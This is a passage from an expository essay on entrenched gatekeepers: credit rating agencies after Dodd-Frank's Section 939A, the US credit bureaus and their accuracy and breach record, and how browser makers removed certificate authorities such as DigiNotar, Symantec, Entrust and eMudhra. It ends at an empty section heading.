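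Section 939A removed the obligation to use credit ratings. Brokers may now follow their own written procedures for deciding whether a bond carries little credit risk, and banks must satisfy themselves that the issuer can meet its commitments. Both may still consult ratings as they did before, and a small bank with no credit analysts has few alternatives.

### Market shares since 2007

The big three's share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8% in 2007, when firms began reporting it, to 96.5% at the end of 2012 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. At that pace, they would still have about 90% in the late 2030s. Their share of revenue was 91.9% in 2023.

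These totals exaggerate the concentration, because more than three-quarters of all ratings are of government bonds, mostly those of the many American cities and public bodies that borrow repeatedly. Without them the big three's share was 79%. The SEC staff's figures for the end of 2023 vary a great deal by type of issuer:

| Issuer | Share of all ratings | Big three's share | Largest other firm |
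|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 76.8% | 98.9% | Kroll, 0.6% |
| Pools of loans (asset-backed securities) | 8.8% | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Financial institutions | 7.4% | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Companies | 5.9% | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Insurers | 1.0% | 58.6% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |

GAO measured concentration in the audit market with an index that adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. On the same index, the whole ratings market scores about 3,670. Without government bonds it scores about 2,300, the same as the audit market in GAO's study.

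Competitors have made substantial progress in rating asset-backed securities. In 2023 Kroll rated every new deal in one large category of commercial mortgage bonds, while Moody's and S&P each rated about half. DBRS rated 88% of student loan deals by value. The old firms dominate most in the simplest products, government and corporate bonds.

Section 939A did not hurt the incumbents' business either. S&P's ratings revenue was $3.3 billion in 2023 and Moody's was $2.9 billion, and in the first half of 2024 these grew by 31% and 35% respectively from a year earlier. Some of that growth came from a recovery in borrowing, which is weak evidence about the agencies themselves. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that the agencies were mainly selling a legal privilege.

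### What kept demand in place

Much of the regulatory licence survived, which partly defends Partnoy's theory. Section 939A binds only federal agencies, but the states regulate insurance, so an American insurer's capital requirement still depends on the ratings of the bonds it owns. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, has been considering whether to keep relying on ratings for some kinds of assets. Congress had no power over foreign regulators. European banks still use ratings to calculate part of their capital requirements, and the European Central Bank uses ratings from a short list of agencies to decide what collateral to accept.

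The rest of the demand comes from private rules. A pension fund that hires someone to manage its bonds writes guidelines on what the manager may buy, and these commonly require ratings from particular agencies, often S&P, Moody's and Fitch. A company that wants to sell bonds to such funds has to hire an agency on their lists, even if it thinks another would do the job better.

Bond indices work the same way. An index is a published basket of bonds, and some indices admit a bond only if specified agencies have rated it. Index funds buy the bonds in the basket. When Bloomberg agreed to count DBRS's ratings for Canadian-dollar bonds in 2018, about 49 more securities entered its Canadian index. An index's choice of agencies matters more than it used to, because index funds' share of the assets in American long-term funds grew from 21% in 2011 to 43% in 2021. Kroll has told Congress that many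 companies won't buy bonds that an index excludes.

This is the coordination problem that Farrell and Klemperer describe. Issuers hire S&P because fund guidelines and index rules require its ratings, and the people who write those guidelines and rules name S&P because it rates nearly everything. A pension fund that rewrote its guidelines alone would take on a lot of paperwork for very little benefit. The SEC can't order them all to change on the same day, because thousands of private parties made this designation themselves.

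Investors also benefit from sharing a rating scale that everyone has used for decades. It lets a fund in Oslo and an insurer in Ohio judge the same bond by the same measure without reading its documents. Many investors may therefore be content to keep using the big three.

### Has anyone lost the status?

The SEC has never fully revoked a credit rating agency's registration, but two agencies have given theirs up. The Japanese agency Rating and Investment Information (2002), which had told the SEC how much the regulatory use of ratings had grown since 1975, registered in 2007 and withdrew in 2011. Morningstar's rating agency withdrew at the end of 2019, after Morningstar had bought DBRS.

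Egan-Jones came closest to being removed. On 22 January 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed securities and government bonds, but not for financial institutions, insurers or companies. The case concerned the firm's 2008 application, in which it claimed to have rated about 150 asset-backed issuers and 50 governments. According to the SEC, it had made none of those ratings publicly available.

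Egan-Jones was allowed to reapply after 18 months but waited until October 2025. The SEC questioned whether the investors' certifications were valid and whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity. According to SEC staff, it had 20 analysts for 14,249 ratings at the end of 2023, or roughly 710 ratings per analyst, compared with about 127 at Kroll. The SEC rejected the application on 12 August 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) said that it expected to address any concerns and that its other registrations were unaffected.

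The large agencies' penalties for the mortgage crisis were mainly financial. S&P settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's did so for $864 million in 2017. The harshest restriction on either came in 2015, when S&P agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage bond for a year. Other agencies took over the work, and S&P later returned to it.

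Both the size of the firms and the nature of their offences may explain why the SEC removed Egan-Jones from two classes of securities but fined S&P. Removing S&P would certainly have been far more disruptive. Egan-Jones had few customers in the two classes it lost, while S&P has more than a million ratings outstanding, and thousands of guidelines and contracts refer to it by name. But a false statement on a form is also simple to prove, whereas a bad rating is an opinion, which the law barred the SEC from regulating. Dodd-Frank later allowed the SEC to revoke a firm's registration for one class of securities if the firm lacks the resources to do the job, and required the SEC to consider whether the firm's ratings in that class had been inaccurate over a sustained period. The SEC has not used this power against any of the three.

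The agencies also rate the US government's own debt. Egan-Jones downgraded it in July 2011, and S&P did the same in August. When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, the firm alleged retaliation, and it withdrew the allegation as part of the settlement. There is no evidence that the action against either firm was a reprisal, but a government that designates the agencies that rate it will face that suspicion whenever it tries to remove one.

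### Would more competitors help?

Congress's remedy in 2006 was more competition, and Egan-Jones argued for the same remedy to the SEC in 2026. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested whether competition improves ratings, using data from 1995 to 2006. Fitch had grown from a minor agency into a serious third competitor, but faster in some industries than in others. They found that ratings from Moody's and S&P were worse where Fitch had grown more. The grades were higher, matched bond yields less closely, and predicted defaults less well.

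*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) shows how this could happen. In their model, an issuer can see the rating an agency would give before deciding whether to buy it, and some investors take published ratings at face value. Adding a second agency lets the issuer shop for the better rating. Agencies inflate ratings most in booms, when more investors take them at face value and an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed.

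Ratings shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a bond deserves a BBB and that each agency independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly rating it A. With one agency, the bond has a 10% chance of an undeserved A. If the issuer can consult three agencies and publish only the best rating, the chance rises to 27%, and with ten agencies it is 65%.

Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) dispute Becker and Milbourn's result because whatever attracted Fitch to an industry might also have raised ratings there. After allowing for fixed differences between industries, they found no sign that competition inflated ratings. Their objection is serious enough to leave the evidence from Fitch inconclusive.

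Other entrants seem to have helped. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) found that when S&P began rating insurers, a market A.M. Best had largely had to itself, it demanded more than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. Strong insurers bought the second rating to show that they could meet its higher standard. Han Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began covering a company that S&P already rated, S&P's ratings responded better to the company's real risk. Investors paid for Egan-Jones's ratings, so S&P could not take business from it by rating companies more generously.

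The effect of a new rater seems to depend on who hires it and what they want from it. Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay the fee before learning the grade and that agencies publish every rating they produce, which would make shopping for ratings pointless. Their remedy would not change the number of agencies.

Having investors pay for ratings doesn't fully solve the problem, because some investors also want generous ratings. An insurer, for example, needs less capital to hold a bond with a higher rating. Insurers increasingly hold loans with private ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer or selected investors. According to the NAIC, small and medium agencies issue over 80% of these ratings. The European agency Scope Ratings (2026) sent the EU's markets regulator Financial Times articles describing a study by American insurance regulators, which found that smaller agencies'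 private ratings were higher on average. Kroll disputes the finding. The NAIC has adopted a procedure that lets its own analysts challenge an individual rating they consider too generous, without affecting the agency's status.

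## Credit bureaus and the people who cannot leave them

An American who takes out a car loan has no say in who keeps the record of it, unlike a company that issues a bond, which can choose which rating agencies to hire. The lender usually reports the loan to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, which keep files on the borrower whether or not the borrower trusts them.

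### Files, scores and who pays for them

About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and others send information to the bureaus, according to the *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The bureaus sort this information into files on some 200 million people and sell reports to lenders, landlords and some employers. Dollars & Sense's *Discredited*, a fiercely critical magazine article, points out that the people in the files can't insist even on a reasonably accurate report, because they aren't the ones paying.

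Credit bureaus can't rely on Social Security numbers alone to match debts to people, because lenders often omit or mistype them. The bureaus will therefore add a debt to a file even when the number doesn't match, if the name, address and other details fit well enough. This puts some people's debts in other people's files. A stricter rule would leave some debts out of the files, which would cost lenders money, so the bureaus have a commercial reason to prefer loose matching.

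Equifax mixed the file of a nurse named Julie Miller with someone else's. She disputed the error seven times, and Equifax sent form letters asking for more proof of her identity. The other two bureaus fixed the problem. Miller sued Equifax, and in 2013 a jury awarded her $18 million, which a judge later reduced.

FICO is separate from the credit bureaus and keeps no credit files. It designs the formula that turns a file into the three-digit score most lenders use. Each bureau runs the formula on its own files, so one person can have three different FICO scores on the same day. In October 2025 FICO offered to sell its scores directly to mortgage lenders instead of through the bureaus, according to *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. FICO still needs the bureaus' files to calculate the scores.

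### What holds the arrangement together

Lenders supply their data voluntarily, so a new bureau would start with almost no records. A credit card company can buy a single report from whichever of the three existing bureaus it prefers. But it has little reason to stop supplying data to the other two, because a borrower who knows that a missed payment will show up at all three is more likely to pay.

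People can stay out of the files only by not borrowing, which can leave them without a credit score. More than 32 million American adults have no score because their files are empty, too thin or too old. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* describes how lenders tend to treat them like people who have failed to repay. A borrower can also freeze a file to stop new lenders from seeing it, which a 2018 law made free. But the bureaus keep collecting data, and the borrower has to lift the freeze to get a loan.

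The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights over their files but no right to leave. They can see what a bureau holds and dispute it, and a lender that turns someone down because of a report must say so. Since amendments in 1996 and 2003, the firms that supply the data must also investigate disputes. But a lender doesn't need the borrower's consent to report a loan. The act also blocks many lawsuits for defamation or negligence over what a bureau reports, unless the bureau meant to do harm.

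The act also doesn't set up a federal licence that a regulator could revoke. Regulators can fine a bureau or order it to change its practices, but in most of the credit market its designation rests on custom.

Mortgages are the main exception. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy home loans from lenders under rules that the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) oversees. For these loans, the two companies require lenders to buy a "tri-merge", a report that combines data from all three bureaus, so a bureau can't lose the business to a rival, however poor its work.

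### How often are the reports wrong?

The FTC published the most careful study of credit report accuracy in 2012. Researchers reviewed 2,968 credit reports with 1,001 people, chosen to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. The participants disputed any error that might affect their credit standing. FICO recalculated the scores, and the researchers compared the old reports with the new ones.

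| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error that might matter | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, and so might have got a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5% |

For more than half of the 129 people, every score changed by less than 20 points. According to the FTC, one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points. If the 5% rate held for everyone with a credit file, about 10 million people would have been in the wrong tier. The same calculation gives 800,000 people with errors of more than 100 points, but that estimate is based on about four participants.

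Both sides were pleased with these results. The FTC's chief economist called them "eye-opening", while the bureaus' trade group issued a statement through PR Newswire titled *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. The two sides disagree partly about what to count. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (2017), which compares the results with those of a 2011 study by the research group PERC, counts reports instead of people and gets a figure of 2%. That figure is fairer for a lender buying one report, but a borrower has three reports, and a lender may buy any of them.

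The study's error count could also be too low or too high, because it treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. A bureau often ends its investigation once the lender repeats what it said before, so the study will have missed some real errors. But a bureau must also delete any item it can't verify in time, so some of the deleted items were probably correct. And people don't dispute mistakes in their own favour, so the study can't measure how often a report makes a borrower look too safe to lenders.

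A year later the researchers interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left something unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau was right and 84 still thought it was wrong. Half of those 84 had decided to drop the matter, most often because it didn't seem important or they had lost interest. Forty percent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the outcome.

Later surveys give higher but less useful figures. Consumer Reports announced in 2021 that more than a third of the consumers it studied had found errors, and *Discredited* cites two newer surveys in which nearly half of reports contained errors. These figures appear to include errors too minor to affect a score, so they don't show that accuracy has worsened.

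The bureaus' handling of complaints is more worrying. They told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), their main federal regulator, that they had given consumers relief in about 25% of complaints in 2019. By 2021 the figure was under 2%. Errors can't have become twelve times rarer in two years, but part of the fall may reflect worse complaints. The bureaus argued that many borrowers were disputing accurate negative information, and credit repair firms do submit complaints in bulk. Democrats in Congress suspected that the bureaus had automated the rejections.

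The bureaus can survive such errors because the lenders who could drop them lose little. A lender with 10,000 customers can tolerate a few hundred wrong scores, some too high and some too low. When a score is too low, the lender may earn a little extra interest, while the borrower might pay too much for a car for five years.

### The Equifax breach

In September 2017 Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses from its systems. The FTC (2019) said the breach affected about 147 million people and alleged that Equifax had failed to take reasonable steps to secure its network. Keeping such data safe is a large part of a bureau's job, so the breach was a strong test of whether misconduct can get a bureau removed.

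The US tax agency, the IRS, had to decide first. It used Equifax to check the identity of taxpayers who telephoned or used its website. According to GAO's ruling on the contract, *Equifax Information Services, LLC* (2017), the IRS had put the work out to bid in June, before the breach was public, and had invited only the three bureaus. Experian won with an offer to do a year's work for $795,200, while Equifax had bid $2,591,200. Equifax filed a protest with GAO on 7 July, which normally stops an agency from going ahead until GAO has ruled.

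Equifax's old contract expired on 29 September, before the protest was decided, and the IRS then gave Equifax a new three-month contract without competition. The new contract was worth $7.25 million, about nine times Experian's price for a whole year, though the two prices may not have covered the same amount of work. The contract papers described the service as "critical" and Equifax as the only company capable of providing it, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *Equifax Compromised the Data of 145 Million Americans* (2017).

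IRS deputy commissioner Jeffrey Tribiano told Congress that the agency had to choose between stopping the service and keeping Equifax until GAO ruled. GAO's spokesman contradicted this in Nextgov's *GAO to IRS* (2017). The law let an agency go ahead despite a protest if doing so was in the country's best interest or the circumstances were urgent, and the IRS apparently chose not to use that power.

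So the IRS had a legal alternative, though it is less clear whether it had a practical one by 29 September. It had tested Experian's connection to its systems in August 2016. But even after GAO ruled, the IRS said that starting the new service would "take some time", Federal News Network reported.

The arrangement lasted two weeks. *IRS suspends $7.25 million Equifax contract after pressure from Congress* (Ohlemacher, 2017) reported that the IRS suspended the contract on 13 October after complaints from both parties in Congress. An Equifax web page had also reportedly been spreading malware, according to FedScoop's *GAO dismisses Equifax protest for controversial IRS contract*. Taxpayers who already had online accounts could still use them, but nobody could open a new one that required the identity check. GAO denied Equifax's protest three days after the suspension, and the IRS was free to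 start work with Experian.

By the measures used for Comodo, this removal was fast, at 36 days from disclosure to suspension, and taxpayers who wanted new accounts bore much of the cost. But Equifax had already lost the work on price, before anyone outside the company could have held the breach against it. The breach cost it only the rest of a three-month extension. Its replacement was also one of the other two bureaus, because the IRS had invited no one else. (The agency later turned to a login company, ID.me.)

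Nobody removed Equifax from credit reporting itself. Senator Sherrod Brown wanted to ban it from all federal contracts, but no ban followed. Mortgage lenders still had to buy its reports, including reports on people whose data it had just lost. FHFA could have temporarily let lenders use only the other two bureaus' reports, which would have been much less disruptive than shutting Equifax down. But even removing Equifax completely would not have recovered the stolen data, and it would have left only two bureaus.

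Equifax's main penalty was a settlement of between $575 million and $700 million, which it agreed to in July 2019 with the FTC, the CFPB and 50 states and territories. That was a serious sum for a company with revenue of about $3.5 billion that year, but it was less than $5 for each person affected. Equifax puts the part of the fund for cash payments, out-of-pocket losses and lost time at about $70 million, or under 50 cents per person, although most of those affected never filed a claim.

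In 2022 Equifax had to admit that it had sent lenders millions of wrong scores because of a coding error, but it has kept growing. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $1.693 billion, 10% more than a year earlier (Equifax, 2026), and in July it announced an agreement to buy Círculo de Crédito, a Mexican credit bureau (Equifax, 2026).

### A second mortgage score from the same three firms

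Regulators have recently done more about FICO than about the bureaus. On 8 July 2025 FHFA announced that lenders could use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said the change took effect immediately, according to American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge*. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Credit Model Updates* (2025) confirmed that the three-report rule still applied.

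In practice, the change took fourteen months. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published their new guidance in April 2026 and admitted only selected lenders at first. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that all other lenders had to keep using the older score, Classic FICO. About 50 lenders took part from May, and Pulte opened the new score to all lenders in early September.

Lenders then adopted VantageScore quickly. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reported that 37% of the conventional loan applications created in Fannie Mae's underwriting system that September included a VantageScore. Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*, reported that the three largest lenders all offered it by October. FICO didn't necessarily lose 37% of the business, because some lenders use VantageScore alongside it. Pennymac,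 one of the three, requires both scores on loans it buys from other lenders if they use VantageScore.

Price was the main complaint against FICO. Pulte claimed FICO had raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the rival score's price as $0.99. FICO has said it will hold its wholesale price at $10 for lenders in its main programme. It has also stopped publishing earnings forecasts, which suggests it no longer knows how much mortgage business it will keep.

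The change could let lenders shop for the higher score, a risk familiar from bond ratings. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher fees on loans to people with lower scores. Until October 2026 lenders had to take 20 points off a VantageScore before looking up the fee, but both scores now use the same table. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. If lenders can look at both scores and submit the higher one, such borrowers will pay lower fees even though they are no more likely to repay. Rocket Mortgage reported that borrowers saved an average of $1,600 with VantageScore, but that average covers only the borrowers who saved something.

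Equifax, Experian and TransUnion created VantageScore and jointly own it. Admitting it to the mortgage market therefore weakened FICO's position and strengthened theirs, as American Banker observed at the time. They can afford to sell the score for next to nothing because nobody can use it without buying their reports. If VantageScore drove FICO out of mortgages, the three bureaus would own both the credit reports and the scoring formula, and borrowers would depend on fewer independent firms than before. FICO has a newer score, FICO Score 10T, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not yet using it in late September 2026, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026).

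### Three reports or two?

Scores are also a small part of the cost of a credit report. Brokers said in January 2026 that a three-bureau report could cost more than $200, while FICO's $10 fee comes to only $30 even if the lender pays it three times. For this reason, Whalen (2026) argued in *Pulte's VantageScore push misses the real fix* that the three-report rule was what needed to change. He wrote that the bureaus would have to clean up their data if lenders could decide how many reports to buy.

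Pulte has called the bureaus "cartel-like" (Sinnock, *Pulte*, 2026), and their trade group answered that they operate legally. In September he said FHFA was "seriously considering" letting lenders use two reports and was studying the use of one (Certified Credit, *VantageScore 4.0 Updates & Implementation*, 2026). The lenders' association wants a single score to be enough for borrowers with strong credit (MBA Newslink, *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*) and has suggested a cut-off of 700. In late October the rule requiring three reports was still in force.

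The bureaus say three reports are critical to the safety of the mortgage industry. They gain from the rule, but the argument has some merit. Lenders have traditionally used the middle of a borrower's three scores, so one bad file does little damage. Suppose a borrower's scores are 720 and 722 at two bureaus and, because of an error, 640 at the third. The middle score is 720, but a lender that bought only two reports and averaged their scores could end up with 680.

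Using fewer reports can also make borrowers look more creditworthy than they are. Finkelstein cites a Bank of America Securities finding that scores rise when lenders use two reports instead of three, whichever scoring model they choose. One possible reason is that a lender could leave out the report with the lowest score. If a borrower's scores are 690, 710 and 730, the middle score is 710, but the average of the best two is 720.

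If FHFA allowed mortgage lenders to use two credit reports instead of three, all three bureaus would remain and keep their files, and most lenders would probably still buy from at least two. But a bureau with bad data could, for the first time, lose mortgage business to the others. VantageScore can't create that risk because lenders who choose it must still order it from all three bureaus. FHFA could make the change by altering a rule, without building a replacement for any bureau.

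### Would a public registry be easier to remove?

The case for keeping credit bureaus in some form is strong. Before computer scoring spread in the 1970s, a loan often depended on a bank employee's opinion of the applicant, and many of those opinions were prejudiced. Shared files let a lender decide within minutes whether to lend to someone it has never met. They also help good borrowers switch banks. Without them, only a borrower's own bank would know that the borrower always pays, so it could charge more without losing the borrower to another lender. A new lender can also learn more from ten years of payments than from one.

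In a 2002 comparison of countries, the economists Tullio Jappelli and Marco Pagano found more bank lending and lower credit risk where lenders shared information about borrowers, whether through private bureaus or public registers. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of sharing from other differences between countries. The findings support the bureaus' claim that their files are useful, but they don't show that these three companies have to be the ones keeping them.

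Amy Traub of the think tank Demos called for a public credit registry in 2019, and Joe Biden's 2020 campaign promised a government-run agency that would compete with the existing bureaus. *Discredited* suggests that the CFPB could run a public registry and that lenders should have to report to it, which would solve the problem of getting data. But an agency that only competed with the bureaus would add a fourth gatekeeper, at least until mortgage rules and lenders' habits allowed people to use it in place of one of the others. It would also start without past credit records unless the law made the bureaus hand theirs over.

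France's central bank, the Banque de France, runs a national register that lists only people who have fallen seriously behind on their loans or gone through a procedure for excessive debt. Lenders must check it before making a consumer loan, and they judge the rest of an applicant's finances from payslips and bank statements. A missed payment stays on the register until the borrower repays, or for five years at most. Someone who has never borrowed is not on it, so France has no equivalent of the 32 million Americans without a credit score.

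The French register has drawbacks. Lenders can't use it to see how much an applicant owes if the payments are up to date, and careful borrowers build no record that they can take to another bank. Parliament tried to create a new register of ordinary loans in 2014, but the Constitutional Council struck the plan down as too great an intrusion on privacy.

A French borrower can't choose another register either, and replacing the Banque de France would probably take an act of parliament. But the bank records only serious repayment problems and doesn't score anyone, so most people never have a reason to want it removed.

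## Website certificate authorities that were removed

Browser makers have removed several certificate authorities since 2011, when Mozilla decided not to remove Comodo. One of those removed had about 30% of the market. By contrast, nobody has removed a national credit bureau or any of the three big rating agencies.

### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate containing the site's name, an expiry date and a public key. The server signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, which it keeps secret, and the browser checks the signature with the public key.

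This proves only that the server holds the key named in the certificate. An impostor could make a certificate in the bank's name, so the browser also checks the authority's signature, usually by following a short chain:

1. The site's certificate carries a signature made with the key of an intermediate certificate, which belongs to the authority.
2. The intermediate certificate carries a signature made with the key of the authority's root certificate.
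3. The root certificate is signed with its own key, which proves nothing. The browser accepts it because it is in the root store.

If a signature is wrong, a certificate has expired or the chain doesn't end at a root in the store, the browser shows a full-page warning. Authorities keep their root keys offline and use intermediates for daily work, so they can replace a stolen intermediate key without replacing the root.

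Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are the main organisations that decide which certificate authorities to trust, and each keeps its own list, called a root store. They require authorities to undergo regular audits and follow rules that the two sides negotiate in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. According to MK's *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list* (2026), every major browser automatically trusts roughly a hundred organisations.

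Chrome's policy requires that a certificate authority's value to users exceed the risk of keeping it. As written, the policy requires the authority to justify staying rather than the browser maker to justify removing it.

### DigiNotar and the Dutch government

DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority that certified many of the Dutch government's websites. On 30 August 2011 it announced that intruders had obtained false certificates. It had detected the attack on 19 July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. In *Operation Black Tulip*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised the delay.

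DigiNotar also understated the damage. Its spokesperson first admitted to "several dozen" false certificates, but the security firm Fox-IT found 531, covering 344 domain names. Somebody had apparently used one of them to get into about 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), described servers without antivirus software and a weak password that opened every machine that issued certificates.

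Within about a week of the announcement, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had moved to reject everything DigiNotar had ever signed. The company was bankrupt three weeks after the announcement.

The Dutch public suffered much of the disruption. The government took over DigiNotar's operations, said it could not guarantee the security of its own websites, and told citizens to go back to pen and paper. At the Dutch state's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates the state used, but it dropped the exemption as the findings got worse. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace their certificates.

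DigiNotar's removal didn't show whether a browser maker could remove a company of Comodo's size. DigiNotar was much smaller, and its failings were worse, since the intruders had reached its own signing systems and it had kept quiet about the breach.

### Symantec

Symantec was much harder to remove. It had bought VeriSign's certificate business and owned other brands such as Thawte and GeoTrust, which together gave it about 30% of the market, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017).

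On 19 January 2017 someone posted evidence of questionable Symantec certificates on a Mozilla discussion list. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was poor. Google put the number of improper certificates at 30,000 and Symantec put it at 127. Google's figure seems to include every certificate issued by partners with unreliable checks.

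In March Google proposed to gradually distrust all of Symantec's existing certificates. CircleID (2017) reported that Symantec "strongly" objected. At the end of July, after months of public argument, Google and others settled on a plan that let Symantec keep selling certificates if another company ran the systems that issued them. Symantec chose a rival, DigiCert, and then decided to sell it its whole certificate business for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert.

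Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out the order in which Chrome then withdrew trust from the old systems:

- Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued after 1 December 2017.
- Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected those issued before 1 June 2016. These were the riskiest, partly because Symantec had not had to publish them all in public logs.
- Chrome 70 rejected the rest, starting with a small share of users in October 2018 and reaching everyone over several weeks.

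Companies that needed more time could switch the block off until 1 January 2019, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018). Google also exempted a few intermediate authorities under Symantec's roots that other organisations ran independently, including some that Google and Apple operated for their own sites.

The removal took 21 months from the January posting, or about three years from an earlier failure in 2015. Site owners had to replace their certificates, and those who renewed from the old systems in late 2017 had to do it twice. DigiCert had to check every customer again, and its customers faced delays until early February 2018 (DigiCert, 2018). Symantec lost its position but was well paid for its customers, which probably made it easier for the company to stop fighting. The sale also combined two large authorities into one.

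### Phased distrust, step by step

For Entrust, a Canadian-founded authority that served banks and governments, Chrome used the gentler method that Mozilla had considered for Comodo, a cut-off date. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a break-in. That spring Entrust had issued thousands of certificates with a technical error and, against the rules, put off revoking them because having to replace them would have disrupted its customers.

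The removal worked like this:

1. On 27 June 2024 Google announced a cut-off date, which it later set at 11 November.
2. Chrome kept Entrust's roots in its store but attached the date to them.
3. Sites with certificates from before the cut-off loaded normally until those certificates expired.
4. Sites with newer Entrust certificates got a full-page warning.
5. Site owners went to another authority when they next had to renew.

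Certificates could then last at most 398 days, so the last Entrust certificates that Chrome still accepted expired by mid-December 2025. Apple's cut-off was 15 November 2024 and Mozilla's was 30 November, according to DigiCert's notice to Entrust customers. 9to5Google listed MoneyGram and the accounting firm EY among the large sites affected. In 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo.

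A cut-off date doesn't work if the authority can backdate certificates. In 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese authority WoSign had done this to get around a ban on an outdated signature method, and it removed WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom. Chrome now applies cut-offs using a timestamp from an independent public log instead of the date the authority writes on the certificate.

Phased distrust also leaves old certificates working, including any bad ones. It therefore suits an authority that has become careless, but not one that has lost control of its keys. An authority that knows it will be removed has less reason to be careful, so Google warns that it may bring the removal forward.

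### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Chrome also refused certificates issued after 31 July 2025 by Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese authority that issued some government certificates, and Netlock, a Hungarian authority. Google's second announcement titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* gave almost the same reasons as for Entrust.

The Indian company eMudhra left the website security business after a researcher exposed a flaw in its private keys. On 17 October 2026 the researcher, known as Wayne, showed browser makers that he could sign messages with the keys of eight eMudhra intermediate certificates. eMudhra had generated the keys with so little randomness that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. The company said that two rounds of audits had missed the flaw over 18 months, according to Reuters' *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger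 global alarm* (2026).

Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediate certificates the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Removing eMudhra's roots would not have been enough, because Sectigo had also signed certificates for the intermediates, which gave them a second chain to a trusted root. Chrome blocked the intermediates' keys, and so every certificate that used them, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

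Chrome then deleted one eMudhra root and began phasing out the other. The Chrome Root Program wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that the company had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe. Chrome would refuse certificates issued under the second root after 16 November, but older ones would keep working.

eMudhra announced that it was leaving the website certificate business voluntarily, although browsers had already blocked its keys. It said it had revoked the affected intermediates within 14 hours and had issued no website certificates from them, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Its shares fell 40% even though website certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue, which suggests that damage to a gatekeeper's reputation can hurt it badly when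 its mistake is public.

eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would have to move, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), and promised customers free replacements. Some people still lost access to sites. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, its public file on the incident, links to reports that two Indian government sites would not load in Firefox, one of them for registering small businesses.

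| | Misconduct made public | New certificates refused | Old certificates refused | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | August 2011 | Within about a week | At the same time | Dutch government and citizens, DigiNotar |
| Symantec | January 2017 (earlier failure in 2015) | December 2017 | April to late 2018 | Site owners, DigiCert |
| Entrust | Over six years to 2024 | November 2024 | Left to expire by December 2025 | Site owners, at renewal; Entrust |
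| eMudhra | October 2026 | Same day to three days for the eight keys; November for the remaining root | One root removed; certificates under the other left to expire | eMudhra, users of sites that failed to load |

Google tolerated Entrust's failures for six years before deciding to remove it. After that decision, Entrust had less than five months left to issue new certificates that Google would trust, so the removal looks faster in the table than it was.

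### Why switching became cheaper

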